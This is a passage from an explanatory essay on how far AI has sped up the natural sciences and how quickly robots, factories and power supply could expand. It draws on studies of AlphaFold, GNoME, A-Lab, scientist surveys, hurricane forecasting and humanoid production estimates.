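Speed can also make mistakes harder to catch. In 2023 a robotic laboratory called A-Lab appeared to have made about 40 new materials in 17 days. Other scientists questioned whether it had identified the materials correctly and whether they were new, and Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged these concerns in *Author Correction*. According to a summary of the correction, checks by hand confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and left four uncertain, and "new" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily to science. Making 36 materials correctly in 17 days is still fast. Because of the doubts about the results, however,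 *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats A-Lab as evidence that robots and software can work together, and does not rely on its count of new materials.

### What past experiments can still tell us

An AI could also look for discoveries in existing data. AlphaFold shows how valuable this can be, and the 25-year delay with CRISPR suggests that other useful facts in the literature have gone unnoticed.

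But old data have gaps that analysis can't fill. Hebenstreit and colleagues point out that published papers often leave out failed experiments and details of how the work was done. Amodei, who used to measure proteins in cells, says that even very large data sets often don't record which type of cell a protein came from, or which part of the cell. An AI might guess some of this from other evidence, but somebody would have to repeat the measurement to check the guess.

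### How long does a decisive test take?

All of these methods work best when tests are quick, because each result can then inform the next idea sooner. The table gives rough times for one decisive test in several fields, and shows how many such tests could fit one after another in ten years.

| Field | Rough time for one test | Successive tests in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Making a new solid material | a day | about 3,650 |
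| Experiments on cells | a week | about 520 |
| Experiments on animals | three months | 40 |
| Clinical trials | three years | 3 |
| Particle physics or fusion, when the test needs a large new machine | 10 to 20 years | 1 or none |
| Human ageing | decades | none |

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first switched it on in 2008. The international partners behind the ITER fusion reactor signed their agreement in 2006 and are still building it. Fusion researchers are in a better position than particle physicists because they can test new control software on existing reactors, where a single run often lasts only seconds. But they have to build a new design to find out whether it can produce power reliably for years. AI might also speed up construction, but that depends on step 3.

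Better drugs could shorten many clinical trials. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The number needed generally falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months might have been enough. But COVID-19 was spreading quickly and made people ill within days. Alzheimer's disease develops over many years, so researchers testing a drug to prevent it have to wait even if the drug works perfectly.

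Amodei hopes for a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that shows early whether a treatment is working. This would shorten a test from several decades to months. Researchers would still have to prove that the biomarker is reliable, since a treatment might improve the measurement without helping anyone live longer. Records of people who gave blood samples decades ago could help, but they can't show how people respond to a treatment that didn't exist then.

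### Which fields does the proponents' reply cover?

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a shortage of experiments would attract people and money. Workers would move into laboratories, where AI scientists might manage them, and robots would later replace them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI researchers to have advantages over human researchers, such as expertise in many fields at once.

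This reply is convincing for materials, catalysts and much of the rest of chemistry, because tests take hours or days, algorithms already reduce the number needed, and more robots can run more tests. It also applies to much of cell biology, though cells grow slowly and scientists can't yet simulate them well. It is much weaker for clinical trials, ageing and particle physics, where extra laboratories don't shorten the wait for results.

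Their tenfold allowance for experiments is harder to defend. In the worked example, speeding up the thinking by another factor of ten saved only ten days on a project that still needed two years of experiments.

Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

An industrial explosion, however, needs better batteries, motors, chips and robots, not a cure for ageing or a new collider. Much of the research behind these involves materials and software that people can test quickly. Durability is the main exception, since a battery that should last ten years needs a long test or a reliable shortcut. So step 2 looks strongest in the fields that step 3 depends on most. But the gains there are likely to be closer to what robotic laboratories have achieved so far than to the 100-fold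 gains that AI may bring to thinking.

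## Has AI sped up the natural sciences so far?

Scientists who use AI generally report that it saves them a lot of time. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Nearly half used AI every day. The average saving was just under seven hours a week, and most of that time went back into research. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) notes that this average covers only the scientists who saved time overall, so the average for the whole sample must be lower.

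Testing has not kept up. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that for about 44%, the main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection.

We would expect a growing backlog if AI sped up one stage of research but not the next. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a year and time to test ten. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory still tests ten, and the backlog grows by ten every year. The laboratory gains only if it can pick the better ideas to test.

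But a backlog can also grow because ideas have become easier to produce and worse. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu acknowledges that the team did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth investigating. He adds that computational fields can test ideas on a computer, which may be why some backlogs shrank.

Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. For someone who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three quarters.

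None of these figures measures how fast research moves. The survey had no comparison group, and Hall warns that recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users. People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 programming tasks. The 16 developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it than without it. AI has improved a lot since then, but people have probably not become much better at judging how much it helps them.

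### Where scientists use it

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on usage records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, and covers 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. The table compares these sessions with how researchers spend their working time, using figures from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026).

| Task | Share of researchers' time | Share of Claude research sessions |
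|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 28.6% | 11.5% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% |
| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% |

Researchers spend more time collecting data than on any other task here, but they seldom use Claude for it. If data collection stayed as slow as it is now and everything else became instant, research would run only 3.5 times as fast. Some data collection happens on a computer, so the limit may be higher. Use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is even more uneven. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of Claude Code's research sessions.

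OpenAI's records show a similar pattern. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. UA.News' *Over two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT for ideas* reports that 251 scientists also answered a survey. They estimated that ChatGPT let them finish research tasks nearly twice as fast, and almost all expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. These scientists had applied for free access to the models, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

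Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all sell AI to scientists, which is a reason to be cautious about the time savings in their data. There is less reason to doubt their data showing that AI rarely helps with experiments, since a company has little to gain from reporting that.

### What happened after AlphaFold

The release of AlphaFold's protein structures gives economists something closer to a real experiment. Solving one structure in a laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers suddenly got free predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins.

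*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins that had no laboratory structure with proteins that already had one, for which a prediction added little. Only 8% of the about 570,000 proteins in a curated database already had a laboratory structure. After the predictions were released, basic research on proteins that had lacked a structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on the others.

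This is good evidence that AI affected later science, but the increase is only relative. The figure would also have gone up if biologists had switched from familiar proteins to neglected ones without doing more research in total.

Hill and Stein found no increase over three years in early drug research on the newly predicted proteins, as measured by tests of whether a potential drug binds to a protein. The data are noisy and omit much of companies' private work, so they could hide a modest effect. Still, the gain seems to shrink with each step away from the prediction. AlphaFold made prediction vastly faster, but basic research shifted by less than half, and no effect has appeared yet in drug discovery.

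Biologists still solve protein structures in the laboratory at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold, and they use its predictions as starting points for interpreting their measurements.

*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) examines which protein structures laboratories chose to solve. The number of new laboratory structures rose by 41% for proteins that AlphaFold predicted with high confidence along their whole length. This is consistent with Hill and Stein, because laboratories could have switched from proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, leaving the total unchanged.

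Most of the extra work went into proteins that laboratories had studied before. Laboratories produced more structures of these proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, which can help with drug design. But the number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and structures with a completely new kind of fold became rarer. Mohnen and Gans worry about the effect on future AI models, which will learn from the structures that laboratories produce now. Even if a model speeds up research today, later models could have less varied data to learn from.

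Other economists are more hopeful. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) treats AlphaFold as evidence that AI can extend science into new areas. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) analysed 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. Google DeepMind funded the analysis, but the Lab had full control over its methods. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the analysis found that structures linked to AlphaFold tend to differ more from known ones, and that clinical articles are twice as likely to cite AlphaFold-related research as to cite typical work in structural biology.

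The citation result may partly reflect who uses AlphaFold. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited peers to use it successfully in their research. Clinicians might have cited these scientists more often anyway. Mohnen and Gans avoid this problem by following the same proteins before and after the release, so their finding about unfamiliar proteins deserves more weight.

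### A drug designed in 18 months

The most advanced test of AI in drug discovery is the trial of rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company announced that the drug's Phase 3 trial had begun on 9 September 2026, and described it as the first of its kind for a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well.

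Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a protein to having a molecule ready for safety testing, which it had by early 2021. Another five and a half years passed before the Phase 3 trial. If approval comes on schedule, the whole project will have taken ten or eleven years, near the lower end of the usual ten to fifteen for a new drug. Making the design stage instant would have saved only another 18 months.

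One drug isn't enough to judge AI's speed, and much of AI's value might come from raising the share of drugs that work. In an earlier trial, the results were encouraging, with patients on the highest dose gaining an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks while those on a placebo lost 20. But the trial had only 71 patients, in four groups, and many drugs have looked good at this stage and then failed.

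Newer systems shorten the early work further. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* discusses Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse. Both did in hours reading and hypothesis-building that would normally take a team weeks or months. Robin proposed a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness, and cell experiments supported the idea. The treatment would still need patient trials, as rentosertib does.

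### Millions of predicted crystals

Materials science has a similar gap between predicting materials and making them. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) described GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 looked stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, or roughly one for every 500 stable candidates.

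That ratio is weak evidence of accuracy, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. The harder problem is that "stable" here means only that the software estimates a crystal has less energy than the other compounds its elements could form. The software doesn't provide a recipe for making the crystal, and it can't show that the crystal would be useful. GNoME's results included 528 promising lithium conductors, for example, but a battery maker also needs a material that is cheap and survives thousands of charges.

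*Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) counts materials science among the fields where AI is producing breakthroughs. Kohli works at Google DeepMind, which developed GNoME, an AI model that predicts new materials. But when the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's predictions in 2024, they found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

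The robotic A-Lab was meant to close the gap by making such materials automatically. Its team later conceded that some of the materials it made might not be new to science. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined every product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials.

Leeman and colleagues' main objection was that A-Lab had often made a disordered material that chemists already knew, and its software had misidentified it as the predicted, ordered one. In the predicted crystals, each element had its own set of positions, whereas in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random. The two arrangements can produce X-ray patterns that are hard to tell apart. The dispute is about whether the software could identify what the robots had made, not how quickly they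 worked. Working faster would make misidentification a bigger problem, since later predictions might rely on the wrong results.

### The study that MIT disowned

For about six months, economists had what looked like excellent evidence that AI speeds up materials science, from discovery to products. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a graduate student at MIT, posted a paper about 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company. He claimed that the company had given an AI tool to randomly chosen teams at different times, which would have allowed a fair comparison. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product prototypes rose by 17%.

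Two leading MIT economists praised the work, and Google DeepMind's essay *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) linked to it within the month. Then outsiders raised doubts and MIT investigated. In May 2025 the university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) now carries a note quoting that statement.

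The paper had fooled people who knew the subject well, probably in part because it reported what many of them already expected. It also claimed to trace the effects of a randomly assigned AI tool through to finished products, which none of the other studies do. Surveys measure time saved, and the AlphaFold studies follow research on proteins. The paper's 44% figure is unreliable, and no trustworthy estimate has replaced it.

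### Why hurricane forecasts improved

Weather forecasting is the clearest success. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Meteorologists use the rule of thumb that weather forecasts gain about one day of lead time per decade, so this improvement equals roughly ten years of ordinary progress.

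The model has also done well on new storms. Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), compared its forecasts with the center's official ones for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted the storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. The comparison covers only part of one season, but it is a hard test because the official forecasters could consult the AI models too.

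Weather forecasting suits AI unusually well. Meteorologists have decades of records of the whole atmosphere, along with the tracks of thousands of past storms. A developer can test a new model against those tracks in an afternoon, and can check its forecast for a new storm within days, without running an experiment.

AI also had the advantage of competing with a slow and expensive method. Traditional forecasts simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers, whereas a trained AI model can produce a forecast in minutes. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), a comparison across many fields, found that this was common. AI mostly matched or improved on the results of heavy simulations with much less computation. In areas where scientists had used ordinary statistics, it more often got better results by using more computation.

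AI weather models still depend on the older physical simulations. Weather stations and satellites leave gaps, and meteorologists use these simulations to fill them and produce the complete records that the AI models are trained on. Few other sciences have so many measurements and such good equations for filling the gaps between them.

### New results in physics and chemistry

AI has also produced new theoretical physics, but experiments have tested little of it. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues studied an interaction between gluons, the particles that bind atomic nuclei together. Physicists had generally assumed that this interaction had zero probability. The team worked out a few cases by hand, GPT-5.2 guessed a general formula from them, and another OpenAI model proved it. The formula applies in a mathematical setting with two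 dimensions of time, or for particles whose momenta involve the square root of −1, so no collider can test it directly.

OpenAI's existence proof for Yang–Mills theory is also mathematics about a theory physicists already use. Results like these belong mostly to step 1.

Chemists can test their results more easily. Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025), in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, used AI to design more than 36 million possible compounds. They made 24, of which seven killed their target bacteria and two of those seven also worked in infected mice. Seven out of 24 is a very good rate for a search of this kind, and it suggests that AI can pick out good ideas as well as generate many. But the researchers could make and test fewer than one in a million of the designs, and neither of the two best compounds had reached human trials when the paper came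 out.

### More papers on fewer topics

Publication records cover far more of science than these individual cases. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used 41 million papers to compare natural scientists who use AI in their research with those who do not, in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*. According to the summary in Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, the AI users publish three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics that scientists study shrinks by nearly 5%, and researchers engage with one another's work 22% less.

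The whole difference in output can't be attributed to AI, because productive scientists with big teams may be quicker to adopt new tools, as Yu's finding about AlphaFold suggests. The study also covers decades of older machine learning, so it is weaker evidence about today's models than its size might suggest.

The narrowing makes sense because AI works best where there is already plenty of data. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about half of respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most said it had made research in their field more ambitious. A 5% narrowing would be worth accepting if discoveries really tripled, but not if the extra papers contain little that is new.

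Persuasion also describes a study, published in *Science* in December 2025, of more than two million preprints (papers that scientists post before peer review). Scientists who used language models posted 36 to 60% more manuscripts. Complex writing used to be a sign that a journal would accept a paper, but among papers written with AI, the more complex ones were less likely to be published. One explanation is that AI lets weak research sound sophisticated, which makes it harder for reviewers to tell which papers are worth reading when they already have more to read.

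### Have discoveries sped up?

AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* warns against measuring scientific progress by the number of papers. The number published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but it argues that actual progress stayed constant or slowed. If something other than the supply of papers limits progress, producing them faster may not help and could make matters worse.

The claim that scientific progress has not sped up at all is hard to check, because nobody has a good measure of it. But validating ideas is a real bottleneck, and some AI developers recognize it too. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question facing policymakers and science funders. Automated laboratories may help, though the Stanford researcher James Zou told Hall that they can be prohibitively expensive and mostly handle certain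 chemistry experiments. Work with animals is much harder to automate.

AI has clearly sped up predictions and many tasks that scientists do at a computer, and it has probably increased the number of papers. Nobody has shown that it has raised the rate of confirmed discoveries or new products across the natural sciences, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because most of these tools are recent. A drug that researchers began designing with AI in 2024 would probably not reach patients until the 2030s, however good the AI was.

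Hurricane forecasting is the main case where faster prediction has already improved something the public relies on. The forecast is itself the product, whereas somebody has to make and test most of the materials and machines needed for step 3.

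## How quickly can designs become robots, factories and power supply?

Robots already do useful physical work without human control, mostly in places that people have arranged to suit them. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain found robots carrying goods through warehouses, delivering food in parts of several cities and inspecting the seabed. Some warehouse robots handled objects as different as books and bags of sweets with over 99% reliability. But no robot could assemble simple flat-pack furniture. In the best attempt, the robot could only position one type of plank while a person did the screwing.

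The robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day, but that is enough only near the fast end of the range. In 20 hours, a robot at a third of human speed does 6.7 hours of human work, which is most of a shift, while one at a tenth of human speed does two hours.

They consider the main bottleneck to be "transfer", the ability to cope with new objects and places without much retraining. A car factory can keep its parts and layout the same for months, but a building site changes every day, so a robot that needs retraining for each new situation is much less useful there.

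Robots' skills are improving quickly, though. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges for robots, such as opening a door with a key, and expected them to take years. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Rivière and Denain add that most of these tasks required less than nine hours of training data each, but that the robots succeeded in only about half of their attempts.

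### Car parts, dishes and laundry

In November 2026 Google DeepMind presented Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot moved metal brackets from bins of loose parts into trays, in the order each car needed. Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate.

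That success rate is impressive for a humanoid but low for a production line. If one bracket in 25 goes wrong, a tray of ten will be right only about two times in three unless somebody or something corrects the mistakes. The robot did fill some gaps in the trays by itself. The task was also made easier by the brackets being rigid and the robot having only one job to learn. Success can vary widely even between similar jobs. The previous version of the model, from July, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

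General-purpose language models can control robots too. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, had such models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

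The models failed mostly at tasks that required using the robot's hands. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that all nine models got full marks for finding their way around a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes. When they got a box onto a shelf, they did it by pressing the box between the robot's palms, without ever closing its fingers around it. A separate program kept the robot balanced throughout. Anthropic has found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, and do much better when they supervise a controller trained for the purpose.

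Real robots also run into problems that no simulation includes. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* gives several examples. One company's robot walked well on almost every surface, but a thick, high-friction carpet tripped it up. Another company simulated a warehouse on the assumption that workers would always walk to the nearest robot, but real workers didn't. A third company's robots shut down while crouching because a chip had slowly bent out of place.

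A hundred attempts are also far too few to show that a robot is ready for a factory. A robot that succeeds in all of them could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%, or 300 failures in every 10,000 movements.

Some of the remaining problems may be easy to fix. In a separate experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra controlled real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. When researchers let it send several commands at once instead of stopping to think after each one, it succeeded in all ten attempts and the median time fell to four minutes. That is still very slow for three bottles, but the improvement didn't require a better model or robot.

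According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, some roboticists think that general models could replace specialised ones entirely, while others object that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run inside a robot. Either way, Astra can help to develop specialised models, for instance by generating training data. Google DeepMind has already done something similar with its language model, which produced thousands of simulations from one real scene and helped to work out why tasks had failed. This is an early example of AI speeding up robotics, though it's unclear how much time it saved.

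### How many robots could the world make?

Even if robots soon became good enough to do most manual work, manufacturers would still have to build them. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Output was doubling every six months for humanoids and every ten months for four-legged robots, but only every eight years for robotic arms, a much older product.

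Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend for humanoids, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. To estimate what a surge in demand would do, they compared the factor by which production grew each year before and after past surges. The last column divides the "after" factor by the "before" factor.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
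|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about none | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about none | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |

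They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, which leaves out rubber and drones. Four-legged robots now multiply about 2.3-fold a year, so a surge of this kind would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5-fold, or a doubling every five to seven months. (Denain and Rivière give five to eight.)

For humanoids, they suppose that growth slows a little and output reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when demand surges. Three years of faster growth would then bring output to between 10 million and 30 million a year. The upper figure looks too high, because output would have to grow 5.3-fold a year for three years, faster than in any of the six cases.

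### Factories and gearboxes

Denain and Rivière also asked what would run out, starting with factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They think six to nine months is realistic in China when money is not a constraint, though ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is faster, taking six to ten months in the United States. Ford converted its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

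Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the factory space humanoids need on the robot maker Agility's 70,000-square-foot plant, where the company aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. At that rate, making ten million robots a year would require about 110 million square feet, which they equate to 20 of Tesla's largest plants. About 40,000 people could build these factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

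Agility's plant currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, far below the target the estimate relies on. But data from car factories support the estimate, since they produce about 0.1 vehicles per square foot and a car is hardly simpler to assemble than a robot.

Most parts would not run out. Manufacturers make about seven billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Precision reducers are in the shortest supply. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so robots need reducers, which are sets of gears between the motor and the joint that trade speed for force. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers. The world makes about three million of these a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids, which is about 30 times the number made in 2025. The supply of a second kind of reducer sets the same limit.

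Those figures assume that robots get every reducer in the world, although other machines need them too. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and think a surge could raise it 10- to 30-fold. However, the current version of Tesla's Optimus robot has about 50 small motor units in each hand. If other companies copied that design, each robot might need three times as many reducers, which could offset much of the growth in supply.

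After accounting for both factories and parts, Denain and Rivière conclude that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. They consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible, and think that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Building factories would take up much of 2028, leaving only about two years to make robots at full speed.

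The "clearly achievable" range is cautious. Going from 200,000 to 3 million robots a year in three years means growing about 2.5-fold a year, roughly the pace assumed just before the surge. Three million robots a year is also small compared with the amount of work to do, at fewer than one for every thousand of the world's workers.

A participant in Asterisk's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects that going from the first fully capable humanoid to 100 million or a billion of them will take 10 to 20 years, and cites the Waymo taxi service's slow growth since its self-driving technology began to work. Denain and Rivière's numbers allow a slightly faster start. If output reached 3 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, the total built would pass 100 million in 2035, about eight years after the surge.

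All of this assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière chose to leave out robots that help build more robots and superhuman AI that directs the work. Proponents of an industrial explosion expect these two things to matter most, so the study describes the starting point of their scenario and can't be used to refute it.

### What money can't hurry

Data centres are a good test of how fast companies can build when they have plenty of money. They need many of the things that robot factories would need, including builders, permits and a lot of electricity. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) puts the leading data centre companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at $715 billion. The entire US energy sector invested slightly less than $600 billion in 2024.

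Investment has expanded AI data centres quickly. The International Energy Agency used satellite images to track 93 large ones. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), their estimated capacity grew tenfold in two years, doubling every seven months, to reach 17 gigawatts, about the output of 17 large nuclear reactors. But the agency chose sites that companies were building or expanding, so fast growth was almost guaranteed. The electricity use of all data centres grew by 17% in 2025, a rate that would double it in a little over four years.

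The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, lists chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment as the main shortages, and expects them to last for years. Packaging is the last stage of chip production, when the maker encloses the silicon and connects it to power and cooling. The best AI systems had less than 150 gigabytes of fast memory in 2023 and will have over 1,000 by 2027, and each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and manufacturers responded by starting new factories. But high prices can do little to increase supply in the short run, because a chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation. The memory shortage could therefore last until at least late 2027.

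Expanding the power supply takes longer still. Transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, take two to three years to arrive after they are ordered, and gas turbines take about five. In many places a new grid connection takes five to ten years. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would use far more power than the local grids can supply at their peak, and the IEA expects developers will never build some of them.

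These waits run at the same time, so the longest one determines the total delay. Suppose a developer orders everything for a data centre on the same day, and the building takes two years, the transformers three and the grid connection seven. The site opens after seven years, even if robots can put up the building in a week.

Some developers try to avoid the grid by generating their own power from gas. The IEA calculates that they need 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because the data centre has to keep running when a generator fails and its demand swings sharply. They also have to wait for turbines. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of such plants but are building only 5.6, according to currentclimatedp's *The IEA Weighs in*. A few have installed jet engines instead, but Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that those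 are now scarce too.

### Which delays could better AI shorten?

Some delays are physical, because concrete has to set and machines take time to make and install. Others are organisational, because somebody has to plan the work, place an order or decide to expand a factory. Permits, lawsuits and local bans cause legal delays. The table roughly sorts the main delays by what seems to be the largest cause of each, since most have more than one.

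| Wait | Rough length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| New robot or car factory in China, at best | 6 to 9 months | Physical |
| The same in most Western countries | 2 years or more | Organisational and legal |
| New chip factory | about 2 years | Physical |
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years | Organisational (a queue of orders) |
| Gas turbine | about 5 years | Organisational (a queue of orders) |
| New transmission line in an advanced economy | 4 to 8 years | Legal |
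| Grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many places | Organisational and legal |

The two rows on factories are the most informative. Steel and concrete behave the same in Shanghai and Ohio, so if a company can build a car plant in eight months in one place, physical limits can't explain most of the two years it takes elsewhere. Similarly, the IEA reported in 2025 that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. Transformers had not become twice as hard to make, so at least half of the wait must be time spent in the queue.

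This supports the proponents' case, because AI should shorten organisational delays more than other kinds. It could plan projects, find substitute parts, and check in hours how a new data centre would affect the grid. It could also get more out of existing equipment. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* recommends faster connections for data centres that agree to cut their demand when the grid is under strain, and notes that AI tools can help grid operators make better use of existing lines. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that the stage Aschenbrenner described, in which AI directs human workers, could in principle come quickly, depending on regulation and how well people adapt.

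But managing a queue better does not eliminate it. A turbine maker has to decide whether to spend years and billions on a new factory, which will stand idle if the AI boom ends early. Orders for tanks and planes collapsed as soon as the Second World War ended. AI could improve the turbine maker's forecast of demand, but it can't guarantee that customers will still be there in ten years.

Another reason for doubt is that construction productivity has barely grown in decades, as Rivière and Denain note. Builders gained computers, design software, mobile phones and better machines in that time, but these did little to raise productivity across the industry. Using AI to plan construction may therefore help less than proponents hope, unless robots can also do the work on site. So far, robots handle single steps such as bricklaying, demolition and surveying. Companies could avoid part of the problem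 by making more of each building in a factory, where robots already work well.

AI seems least able to shorten legal delays. It can draft a permit application overnight and could help officials review it faster. But the public still needs time to respond to a consultation, and AI also makes objections easier to write. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 US data centre projects worth $98 billion. Governments can remove these delays whenever they choose, as they often do in wartime, and many already offer data centres tax breaks and faster permits. Companies can also build where permits come quickly, so strict rules in one country slow that country much more than they slow the world.

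## How fast could an industry without human workers grow?

Denain and Rivière left out robots that build other robots, but Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought focus on them in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect physical production to speed up in three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Next, robots replace those workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Finally, very small machines take over production.

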